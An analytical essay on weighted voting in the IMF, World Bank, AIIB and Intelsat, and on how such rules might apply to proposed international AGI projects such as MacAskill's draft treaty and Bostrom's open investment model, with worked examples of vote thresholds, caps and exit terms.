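The most important decisions need a "super majority", meaning two-thirds of the governors, who together hold at least three-quarters of the votes. These decisions include raising the bank's capital, increasing one member's subscription, changing the size of the board, and electing or removing the president.

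China began with 26.06 percent of the votes in the AIIB, according to *Doing the Math on AIIB Governance* (Higashikokubaru 2015), and now has 26.4 percent. Either share is enough to block a super majority alone. The AIIB acknowledged in a 2020 filing for American investors that any member with more than 25 percent could do so.

China's margin over the blocking share is thus about 1.4 points, almost the same as the American margin of 1.49 at the IMF. Only a capital increase could take China below 25 percent, and China can block one. It would also have the right to buy its portion of the new shares. The treaty allotted China 297,804 of the bank's million shares. If the bank issued every remaining share to other countries, shares and founders' votes would come to 1,034,200. These make up 88 percent of all votes, so there would be about 1,175,000 votes in all. China's shares and founder's votes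 would be 25.4 percent of that, even before its basic votes, however many countries joined.

So China used much the same devices that had limited its own rise elsewhere: a supermajority requirement that the largest member has just enough votes to block, and a right for members to keep their percentage. Unlike the American veto, China's also covers the choice of president. The World Bank's president has always been an American, but only by custom.

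Smaller members also got some protection. More than a third of the governors can block a super majority, however few votes they hold, so any 20 of the 57 founders could block one. Directors who represent several countries can cast each country's votes separately, which IMF directors cannot do.

### Did the new bank change the old ones?

Observers disagree about what China wanted from the AIIB. Brookings' *China's emerging institutional statecraft* (2017) describes three views of China's wider strategy: that China is becoming a constructive member of existing bodies, that it takes part in them but uses leverage to extract concessions, and that it is trying to undermine and work around them. Only the second view implies that founding the AIIB should have won China more votes in Washington.

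Events after January 2016, when the AIIB opened and the IMF's 2010 quota package took effect, appear at first to support Lipscy. Members of the World Bank, which had gained a competitor in the AIIB, agreed in 2018 to raise China's share. The IMF gained no new competitor, and none of its members' quota shares has changed since the 2010 package took effect.

The dates weaken the case that the AIIB helped China gain votes at the World Bank. World Bank members had endorsed the principles behind the 2018 agreement in 2015, and China had gained more voting power in the two rounds of 2008 and 2010, before the AIIB existed, than it did in 2018. After 2018 the AIIB kept operating, but the next two World Bank reviews produced no change in voting power. The Bretton Woods Project concludes that the reviews of 2015 and 2020 did not meaningfully change the balance of power. That is fair as a description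 of the overall distribution, but it understates China's gain in 2018. The AIIB probably helped China only once and by a small amount, if at all.

It's also hard to find any effect of the AIIB at the IMF. Congress approved the 2010 package in December 2015, after the AIIB's treaty was signed but before the bank opened, and embarrassment over the new bank may have helped. But the package was already five years old, so the AIIB can at most have sped up a concession the American government had already made. In 2011, again before the AIIB existed, the IMF created a post of deputy managing director that has since gone to Chinese citizens. The World Bank has had a Chinese managing director since 2024. These posts bring influence and recognition without requiring any government to give up votes.

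China has not founded a rival to the IMF, though it has the money to do so. The Congressional Research Service puts China's foreign reserves at $3.5 trillion, more than all the resources committed to the main lending arms of the IMF and the World Bank together. The nearest thing to a rival in East Asia is a $240 billion arrangement under which governments promise to lend each other currency in a crisis. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026), from the office that monitors the region's economies for those governments, lists China and Hong Kong together as holding 28.41 percent of the votes, the same as Japan. The members have tied most of the arrangement's lending to IMF programmes, so it supplements the IMF more than it competes with it. This is good support for Lipscy's claim that crisis lending is hard to duplicate.

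China's other lending gives it influence that doesn't depend on votes. When a country that owes China money needs an IMF programme, the IMF may have to wait for Chinese creditors to accept a restructuring, whatever China's voting share. A government with that much bargaining power may care less about its votes. The outside option could then have the opposite effect from the one Lipscy expects. China could tolerate its low share because it has alternatives, and the United States could refuse to raise it because China is unlikely to leave. China still borrows from the World Bank, and the AIIB cooperates with the Bank.

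### Agreements with an end date

The promise in Intelsat's interim agreements to reopen the terms by 1969 suggests a third explanation. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models governments that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided. A government may refuse to sign a permanent agreement for fear of being stuck with a bad bargain. If the agreement lasts only a limited time, governments can see how it works and then rebalance it.

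In her model, the more uncertain governments are about how gains will be divided, the more they want an agreement of limited duration that they can then renegotiate. They want this less when there is a lot of noise, meaning variation in results unrelated to the agreement, because waiting then teaches them little about whether the bargain was bad. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments concluded in 1968 for an initial 25 years and extended indefinitely in 1995. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested the idea on a random sample of treaties and found that limited durations were more common where governments faced more uncertainty.

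Intelsat's founders were very uncertain about satellites and traffic, but they agreed that the American lead would shrink. Their situation was closer to Fearon's problem, a shift in power that everyone expects, than to Koremenos's problem of uncertainty. A fixed date can help with either problem.

But the IMF and the Bank schedule renegotiations too, and only one of their last five reviews (two at the IMF and three at the Bank) changed any shares. In all three bodies, the old terms continued if talks failed. An agreement that expired would put more pressure on the member that likes the present terms, but the whole body could be lost if talks failed.

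The scope of the talks may matter more than the date. Intelsat's conference renegotiated the manager, the votes, the legal form and the members' freedom to launch their own satellites together, so delegates could give way on one issue and gain on another. Members have less to trade in a review of shares alone, because every percentage point that one gains has to come from the others. The IMF's 2010 package also combined several subjects, but that let Congress hold up all of them.

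### Allies and competitors

The countries that gained from the American retreat in Intelsat were mostly allies of the United States, and so was Japan when the United States made room for it at the World Bank. China is a strategic competitor. Vestergaard and Wade's interviews suggest this is a main reason for the deadlock at the Bank, and American officials also have specific grievances. The Congressional Research Service lists reports that Chinese officials pressed Taiwanese employees of the Bank to get Chinese passports, blocked a Bank report that recommended reforming China's state-owned companies, and pressured staff to improve China's rating in a well-known publication. An American government that believes these reports has a reason to refuse China votes, and it would not have had that reason with Japan or Canada.

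Rivalry cannot fully explain the delay, because the votes of American allies lagged too. Lipscy compares the IMF votes of the seven large industrial democracies with the size of their economies and finds that the votes of Germany, Italy and Japan lagged behind their economies for more than half a century after the Second World War. All three were American allies for most of that time.

Some of today's mismatches have no obvious connection with rivalry. Vestergaard and Wade point out that Argentina holds a larger share of the World Bank than Indonesia, though its economy is little more than a third the size, and that Saudi Arabia holds almost two and a half times as much as Turkey, whose economy is larger. India has fewer votes than either Britain or France, though its economy is larger than both. The United States has no quarrel with India or Indonesia comparable to its rivalry with China.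 These gaps seem to arise simply because members can keep their shares until they agree to give them up.

The American attitude to China has also changed. The Obama administration supported the 2010 package, which gave China a larger share of IMF votes. Rivalry with China therefore better explains why redistribution stopped than why it was always slow.

### Explanations that three bodies cannot separate

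Dividing the history into episodes gives five cases instead of three, though they are not independent of one another.

| Episode | Automatic change? | Good alternatives for members? | Reviews or renegotiation scheduled? | Who was rising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1973 | Yes | Few at first, many by the late 1980s | Yes | Mostly American allies | Votes followed use within about a year |
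| Japan at the World Bank, 1980s | No | Yes | No regular share reviews | An ally | Second place within the decade |
| Japan at the IMF, from 1980 | No | Few | Yes | An ally | A comparable rise in the early 1990s |
| China at the World Bank, from 2008 | No | Yes | Yes, from 2010 | A competitor | Share doubled by 2018, then stopped |
| China at the IMF, from 2001 | No | Few | Yes | A competitor | Share doubled by 2016, then stopped |

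The two Japanese episodes make the cleanest comparison because they involve the same rising country in the same period. They suggest that outside options help votes follow power and that scheduled reviews alone are not enough. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of competition from that of the Bank's lower threshold for issuing shares. Japan could also threaten to withhold donations to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, and it had no equally convenient way to put pressure on the IMF.

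Comparing Japan with China at the Bank holds the institution constant and suggests that rivalry matters, but the two countries also differed in size. The Bank's formula, based on output alone and before compression, would give China about nine points more than it has, all of them from other members. Powell's work on shifting power suggests that even friendly countries would find it hard to agree on a change that large. China also has less to withhold than Japan had, because its donations to the fund are still small for its economy.

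Intelsat is the hardest case to learn from because it differed from the other two bodies in nearly every way. It had an automatic rule, a planned conference on its whole constitution and mostly friendly members. The sums were small, and a member whose share fell got money back. Any of these could have made the American retreat easier, and neither of the other bodies offers an example with just one of them. The automatic rule is the best-supported direct cause of the yearly changes after 1973, because members did not have to agree to each one. It is harder to explain why the rule survived. The Soviet Union stayed out, so the rule never had to transfer votes from the United States to a strategic competitor. Intelsat's record therefore doesn't show whether the Americans would have tolerated the rule if the Soviet Union had joined and its traffic had grown.

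## Proposals for a shared AI project with weighted votes

The most detailed plan for applying Intelsat's rules to AI comes from Forethought, a research group. In its 2025 report on Intelsat, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar asked how several governments might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. They defined AGI as AI that can match the ablest people at practically all economically valuable mental work. MacAskill, a philosopher, followed with a draft treaty in January 2026 that uses a stricter definition, under which the AI must do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Under the treaty, reaching that threshold starts the countdown to new voting rules.

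### Lessons from Intelsat

MacAskill and Hadshar infer from Intelsat's first terms that the United States might accept a joint AGI project if it held most of the votes and needed its allies' votes only for important decisions. They also favour starting with a few allies. In 1962 American officials kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the Intelsat talks because they feared Soviet delays and expected demands for one vote per country. Intelsat's founders signed within two years. Other countries could join an AGI project later, with less access to the technology. Leaving China out would make agreement easier, but including it could reduce the risk of a race or a war.

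Interim terms would let the founders postpone their hardest disagreements. But in 1964 the United States gave up influence it expected to lose anyway. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States might refuse the same deal if it expected its lead in AI to grow. A promised renegotiation could help its partners if it fell behind, much as it did in 1971, but the United States would have little reason to keep the promise if it pulled further ahead.

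AGI also differs from satellites in ways that affect the bargain. The report puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Even a small share might therefore satisfy an ally, but the reward for breaking the agreement would be larger too. AGI would also matter more to armed forces, for planning, cyberattacks and weapons research, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Even with satellites, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes.

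In the 1960s the United States needed other countries for ground stations and radio frequencies, but not for satellite technology. AI depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and nobody can currently replace either, so allies have more bargaining power than Europe had. They might hold out for better terms. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that Intelsat's founders agreed quickly partly because Europe was so weak.

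### Fifty-two percent for the United States

MacAskill's draft treaty is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would pay one or more AI companies to build AGI and would own the results. Members would have votes according to their equity, or ownership share.

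| Owner | Percentage of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Later members and investors, who buy in stages | 23 | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | None mentioned |

Half of the last group's equity would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained very large AI models without the project's permission. Members would also need permission for any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ calculations.

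The United States could make most decisions alone. The plan's core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries need meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for these:

- choosing the company that develops AGI;
- limiting what values the AI may have, for example so that it is not loyal to one country;
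- deploying a model, releasing it for others to copy, or passing the rights to a company;
- excluding an applicant, or ruling on whether a country is in good standing;
- adopting the safety policy for development;
- enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty.

It is unclear whether the two-thirds is a share of all votes and voteless shares together or only of the shares that carry votes. Suppose that companies bought all 23 percent on sale and that the 10 percent for countries in good standing carried no votes, so that only the founders' 67 percent did. If only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 points, or 78 percent, and could make even these decisions alone. If all shares counted, the founders would need 66.7 of their 67 points, so any founder with more than a third of a point would have a veto.

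In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree. The treaty text leaves out this second test. It would be worth more to the partners than a few extra points of equity, because the United States would need five of them however votes were counted.

Under the plan MacAskill calls "Intelsat for AGI", the founders' shares would not change with their later contributions, the size of their economies or their use of AI. Changing the shares would require an amendment, which the United States could block. In this respect the plan is closer to the IMF than to Intelsat after 1973.

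Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that votes should be fixed because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. But this danger comes from basing votes on population, so it is not a reason to avoid adjusting votes to match what members pay.

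If the United States fell behind, it would still have 52 percent of the votes, and its partners could not easily turn elsewhere. Permission to train large models outside the project is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could grant it to American companies and refuse it to Dutch ones. The draft also has no clause on members leaving.

If the United States pulled further ahead, its partners would have to rely on the promise of permanent terms, due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft does not say who would call the talks on those terms or what would happen if they failed. Forethought favours waiting because AGI could help people design better institutions. But Forethought also thinks the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. The talks could therefore begin when the United States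 no longer needed anyone's agreement, an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem.

MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. He would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. He would also encrypt the AI model and divide it among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock it. He thinks the United States might not accept the switches, and the treaty text includes neither them nor the divided model. Without these two safeguards, the partners would have little protection if the United States took over the project.

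### Influence through tradable shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes a model based on companies instead of a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would be encouraged to buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products. It would promise not to seize the companies or force out foreign owners. The model might limit any one country's holding, such as to 20 percent.

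Shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could buy class A, but classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, with class C for founding parties. If class C made up 1 percent of a company's shares and class A the rest, class C would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom hopes that both profits and votes will spread widely, but wide ownership of the shares would not guarantee that the votes were widely spread.

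A country could gain influence without a renegotiation by buying shares from anyone willing to sell, but American officials who review foreign investment could block a large purchase or restrict the voting rights that came with it. If the leading company fell behind, its shareholders could sell and invest in a competitor. If it pulled further ahead, foreign shareholders would become richer, but the American government could restrict sales of the company's products abroad. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China might therefore keep their own projects even if they held shares.

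In June 2026 the American government used export controls to force the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5, then the leading AI model. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the government acted for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Owning shares in the company would not have given allies a way to stop the withdrawal.

Bostrom prefers his model to an Intelsat-like body partly because it needs no new treaty, can raise private money and would suit the existing AI companies better. He also argues that American law protects property more reliably than international agreements. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. American courts let a new statute override an older treaty, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners,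 including foreigners, for property it takes.

Compensation is more useful to an ordinary investor than to a government that bought shares to have a say over AGI. A court could make the United States pay for the shares, but the payment would not restore the votes. Bostrom grants that some governments might see a joint body as more legitimate and might prefer one whose profits the United States could not tax.

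A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the model would give a huge windfall to founders and early investors, whom the reader blamed for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rates stopped well short of confiscation. Another reader doubted that the model would work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom accepted that this made a Chinese version less likely, but thought it would still be better than a secret state project.

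### Can partners keep a secret?

Bostrom doubts that an international project could stop spies from stealing its models and methods, even if only allies took part. To reduce this risk, Forethought proposes keeping the founding group small, requiring strong security from its contractors, and giving each founder only an encrypted part of the model. Countries with a stake in the project would also have less reason to build their own AI, which could leak too.

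These measures would help, but they have limits. MacAskill points to the intelligence that five of his proposed founders already share, but the other four are outside that arrangement. Encryption protects a finished model better than the ideas behind it, which researchers can take with them when they leave.

### Why would the United States join?

MacAskill thinks partners could offer the United States money, researchers and first claim on advanced chips. The money might not be very persuasive. Countries in good standing would get their 10 percent free, so if investors bought everything on sale, the United States would put up about 58 percent of the capital for 52 percent of the profits. If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as MacAskill expects, the eight other founders would pay about $167 billion of that.

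Partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or build a rival. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and might soon lead to AI far beyond human ability. But he thinks that American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, and that this would make a joint project less likely.

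The partners' alternative to a shared project is expensive. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, and suggests that these countries pool the first stage of training and concentrate on promising areas where they don't need to match the leaders' scale.

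Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, including the price of about three million advanced chips. In his version, only the core members would have full votes, but other countries could pay for guaranteed access. A member that left early would lose its investment, which should discourage the United States from luring members away one at a time. Leicht still doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join. All three are founders in MacAskill's plan, where the partners' influence depends partly on their willingness to make such threats.

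### Is 52 percent too much?

A partner might reasonably ask why it should pay for a project that another country controls. MacAskill answers that the likely alternative is AGI under American control with no partners, and that the United States is more likely to accept limits on a few decisions than on many. He acknowledges that his proposed group of founders is unrepresentative, and that choosing it is unjust to most of the world's population.

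His answer is strongest when partners want to stop something, such as the release of an unsafe model. The plan helps them much less when they want the United States to act. Enforcing the agreements takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

### One project or several

Centralizing AGI development could be dangerous however the votes are divided. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. MacAskill argues for a single project because, without competitors close behind, it could pause for a few months at a critical point to work on safety. He expects governments that fear one another to insist on checks and balances. That argument depends on the partners keeping their powers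 if the United States pulls ahead.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

Bostrom's proposal allows for one company or several. In either case, the company and its host government would both have to approve a new AI model, so either could stop it. This is an advantage over a project that a single government runs, but it gives other countries little protection when the company and its government both want to go ahead.

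### Voting rules in government plans

Most official plans from 2026 concern regulating AI, not owning it jointly. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body. By October, more than 30 countries had signed the call, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The signatories proposed exploring an institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of ability. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

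China has chosen equal votes for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai in July. The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and common standards, not to build AGI. International law professor Magliveras (2026) says members will try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. A meeting needs 20 of the 29 members present, so 14 could pass a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras says 13, but that is just under two-thirds.) Members' contributions will differ, but the largest contributor will have no extra votes and no veto.

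The European Union ties votes to money for computing centres, though not for AGI itself. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets rules for AI gigafactories, which are large centres for developing and running very large AI models. A consortium runs each one, and a public body must approve certain changes, such as a new owner or purpose. When the governing board of the EU's supercomputing partnership makes decisions about that public body, the participating states vote in proportion to what they have committed to that centre. A decision needs 75 percent of all votes, including those of absent members. Choosing which centres to support instead requires the agreement of the Union and of 55 percent of the participating member states, representing 65 percent of their combined population.

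Each gigafactory has its own set of votes, which are based on countries' contributions to it. A country whose economy grows can therefore gain influence by paying for the next gigafactory, while the countries that paid for earlier ones keep their votes in those.

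## Choosing weights, thresholds and reviews for a shared AI project

Suppose four governments own an AI project together. A has 52 percent of the votes, as the United States would under MacAskill's draft treaty, B has 20, C has 15 and D has 13. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, and major ones need 65 percent. A can make ordinary decisions alone, and it can block major ones because the others have only 48 percent. To pass a major decision, A needs the support of any one partner, even D. The other three can block a major decision only if they all refuse to support it.

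At first these shares match what the members pay in. A few years later C is spending far more, and the contributions are A 34 percent, B 18, C 36 and D 12. If A keeps paying $52 billion a year while the total rises from $100 billion to $153 billion, its contribution falls to 34 percent of the total.

### Four rules for the same shift

| Rule | A's votes | C's votes | Who can block a major decision alone |
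|---|---|---|---|
| Shares stay fixed | 52 | 15 | A |
| Votes match contributions at once | 34 | 36 | C |
| Each review closes half of the gap | 43 after the first review, 34.56 after the fifth | 25.5, then 35.34 | A until the fifth review, then C |
| Any change needs 85 percent of the votes | 52, if A refuses | 15 | A |

With fixed shares, A keeps its majority and C pays 36 percent of the costs for 15 percent of the votes. The 85 percent rule has the same result unless A agrees to a change. It also lets B, but not C, veto reweighting.

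With immediate reweighting, A loses its majority and its veto on the same day. C gains a veto, and B, C and D, who together hold 66 percent of the vote, can now pass a major decision against A's wishes.

If each review closes half of the gap, A's share after n reviews is 34 + 18/2ⁿ and C's is 36 − 21/2ⁿ.

| Review | A | B | C | D | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 20 | 15 | 13 | A |
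| 1 | 43 | 19 | 25.5 | 12.5 | A |
| 2 | 38.5 | 18.5 | 30.75 | 12.25 | A |
| 3 | 36.25 | 18.25 | 33.38 | 12.13 | A |
| 4 | 35.13 | 18.13 | 34.69 | 12.06 | A |
| 5 | 34.56 | 18.06 | 35.34 | 12.03 | C |

A loses its majority at the first review but keeps its veto through the fourth, when it has an eighth of a point more than it needs. The veto passes to C at the fifth review, which would come after five years if reviews were annual, or after 25 if they were held every five years, as at the IMF. If each review closed three-quarters of the gap, the veto would pass at the third review.

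The distribution of votes changes at every review, but power over major decisions, as measured by the Banzhaf index, changes only twice. A's share of that power falls from 7/10 at the start to 5/10 after the first review and 3/10 after the fifth, while C's rises from 1/10 to 3/10 and then 5/10. B and D have 1/10 each throughout.

The outcome is also very sensitive to the threshold. If major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes instead of 65 percent, A could still block them with its 34 percent, and C would gain a veto at the third review. A government that foresaw the shift could protect its veto by asking to raise the threshold by less than two percentage points, much as the United States did at the IMF in 1976.

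### Who would join, and when A would leave

A would join most readily under fixed shares or the 85 percent rule, since under either it would keep its veto unless it agreed to give it up. C might accept fixed shares if it had no good alternative, but it would have little reason to raise its contribution from 15 percent to 36, so the extra money might never arrive. A could therefore gain from a rule that moves votes, even if it expects to lose some of its own.

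B gains a lot from reweighting, even though its share hardly changes. With fixed shares, it has no influence on ordinary decisions. Once A has 34 percent and C has 36, any two of A, B and C can pass an ordinary decision, so B is as powerful as either of them. D does worse than B, because under the gradual rule its votes can tip an ordinary decision after the first and second reviews but never from the third review on.

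If nobody knows whose contributions will grow, A too may like automatic reweighting. But if A's contribution rose to 70 percent, A could pass every major decision alone, and its partners would have paid for a project they had no say in.

A's reasons for leaving are mostly about control. If profits grow in line with the project and members divide them by contribution, 34 percent of the larger project is worth as much to A as 52 percent of the smaller one. Under immediate reweighting, A would be most tempted to leave just before the reset, while it could still block any response by the others. Under the gradual rule, that temptation would peak between the fourth and fifth reviews. By then A would supply only a third of the resources, so going alone would be harder than at the start, unless most of the chips and the best model were on its territory.

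Under the 85 percent rule, C is more likely to leave, or to stay and spend its next billion on a project of its own. I expect the gradual rule with annual reviews to work best at keeping the four together, because it rewards C's first payments quickly and gives A several years to get used to a smaller role.

### What to weigh

Money is the easiest contribution to count, but Forethought's draft treaty also lets members pay in services or products, which somebody would have to price. A member that supplied chips would want them counted at the price it paid, while its partners would prefer their current market price. Members also have to choose how far back to count. If A pays 52 percent of the costs for five years and 34 percent for the next two, with the same total each year, it has paid 46.9 percent of the seven-year total. Counting only the last two years gives it 34 percent. A member that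 expects its share of the costs to fall will therefore want to count more years.

Estimates of a country's share of computing power vary widely with the method, even though this measure looks more objective. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts China's share of the computing power acquired since 2022 at about 10 percent, including chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts the share at about 18 percent by number of chips, which is higher because China relies more on weaker chips. In May 2025, Epoch AI found 15 percent when it measured the performance of chip clusters located in China. It also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, not counting smuggled chips. These figures do not show a trend, because their dates and methods differ, but a gap between 5 and 18 percent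 could easily decide who has a veto.

Some chips are also hard to find. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data are opaque. Regulators could use location verification, which checks where a chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in it among American policymakers, who want to catch smugglers. Location verification would help a shared project confirm that a member's chips exist, but it would not show who benefits from them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely from other countries, and according to Epoch AI, Chinese customers can generally rent computing power abroad legally.

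Intelsat weighted votes by use. For AI, this would mean counting what each member's government, companies and citizens pay for the project's models. Use differs from ownership, since Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they run on. For instance, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of how much computing power the main developers use, so outsiders can already measure such use roughly.

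Members could manipulate votes based on use. A telephone call needed two people who wanted to talk, but a government could have software send the project's models millions of pointless requests. Charging for each request would make these votes cost money, but a member with a large share would get part of the money back as profit. A multinational company could also move its account to whichever country wanted votes. And a member that wanted more influence would have a reason to put AI to work faster than it otherwise would, which a safety-minded project probably shouldn't reward.

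Talent is the hardest contribution to weigh. A Canadian researcher who trained in Britain and works in California could count as a contribution from any of three members, and one outstanding researcher may contribute more than ten ordinary ones. The project could instead measure talent in money, by crediting each member at a standard rate for the salaries of the staff it lends.

Recent payments to the project are probably the best basis for votes, because auditors can check them and they measure what a member has given up. Chips could count at their market price on the day of delivery, but only if the project controls them. Members that want to reward talent or use of the project can do so through salaries or profits without changing the votes.

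### Caps and floors

A cap on voting share would guard against a rise in A's contribution. The danger is real, because about 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States could pass a major decision alone at a 65 percent threshold, even in a project that every country joined. With its share capped at 52 percent, it would need at least one partner.

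A lower cap could remove vetoes altogether. With a cap of 35 percent and the excess split equally, as at Intelsat, A would start with 35 percent, B with 25.67, C with 20.67 and D with 18.67. The other three would together have exactly the 65 percent they need to overrule A. But A would be paying 52 percent of the costs and would probably refuse to join.

Floors protect declining members, but they can also deny other members a veto. Suppose A's votes can never fall below 36 percent, and the others divide the remaining 64 percent in proportion to what they pay. After the shift, A would keep its veto, but C would have 34.91 percent, just too little for one, even though it would be the largest contributor. If the floor were 35.1 percent, both would have a veto. Members should work out such cases before they sign, because a difference of one point can look like a detail in the negotiations.

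### Which decisions need more than a majority

With fixed shares, B, C and D have no power outside the list of major decisions, so they will want a long list. But a long list also gives A more decisions to block. It makes sense to limit the list to decisions that members cannot easily reverse, such as releasing a model for anyone to copy, changing the threshold, or amending the formula for votes. Applying the formula should not be on the list, or every review would become a negotiation.

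How the treaty words a decision can matter as much as the threshold. If training continues until 65 percent vote to stop it, A can keep it going alone. If each new stage of training needs 65 percent to begin, B, C and D can stop it together, because a pause is now the default. Partners that worry most about an unsafe model should care more about this wording than about a few extra percentage points of equity.

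### Interim terms and national approval

Interim terms need a rule for what happens if talks on permanent terms fail. Members could agree that votes would then automatically follow contributions, instead of continuing the old terms or dissolving the project. Each member could work out in advance what it would lose if talks failed, and A would have a reason to settle early in exchange for a floor or a slower transition.

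The end should be a calendar date. The draft treaty ties it partly to the arrival of AGI, and Forethought would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Members would then fight over who sat on the committee, because its finding would start the countdown to new votes.

Each national legislature could approve the formula and a ceiling on its country's payments once, when the country joins. Legislatures would still control the money. If C's parliament refused to pay for a larger share, C's votes would not increase that year, but the other members would not have to wait. A's votes could fall without any action by A's legislature, which would avoid delays like those Congress has caused at the IMF. The first approval would be hard to get, because A's legislators would have to accept in advance that their country might lose its veto.

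### Terms of exit

The rules on what a departing member may take with it affect how far votes bind those who stay. If A could leave with a copy of the newest model, it could ignore a lost vote and lose little. If it had to leave everything behind, it might never join. A reasonable compromise would return A's capital over several years and let it keep using existing models on the project's computers, but not copy them. In Powell's terms, this compromise makes going alone less valuable and so increases the surplus from staying together.

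Notice periods matter more for an AI project than they did for satellites, because a member that had to give a year's notice would have time to copy whatever it could reach. The project would therefore need to cut off that member's access to unreleased models as soon as it received the notice. Small members might reasonably get easier exit terms than A, because their departure would do less damage and the freedom to leave is one of their few protections.

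### How fast does AI power shift?

All these rules work only if power shifts slowly enough for reviews to keep up and a member in the lead respects the result, and either condition could fail.

The best AI model rarely stays the best for long. Epoch AI combined the results of more than 50 tests into one index and found 17 successive leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, so an annual review would miss around seven changes of leader. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but no model since has led for 100 days. Some of the changes reflect differences too small to be statistically significant, so the true turnover is a little slower.

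Most of this turnover is weak evidence of how countries compare. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held the six longest leads. Qwen3.7-Max, a Chinese model from May 2026, scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

A project that gave votes for having the best model would first have to agree on a test, because other tests give a different picture of the gap between the United States and China. The Next Web (2026) reports, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on a public leaderboard, only 39 points ahead. That June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US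 to a record-low 6%* (2026). But in a British and American study of cyberattack ability the next month, China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

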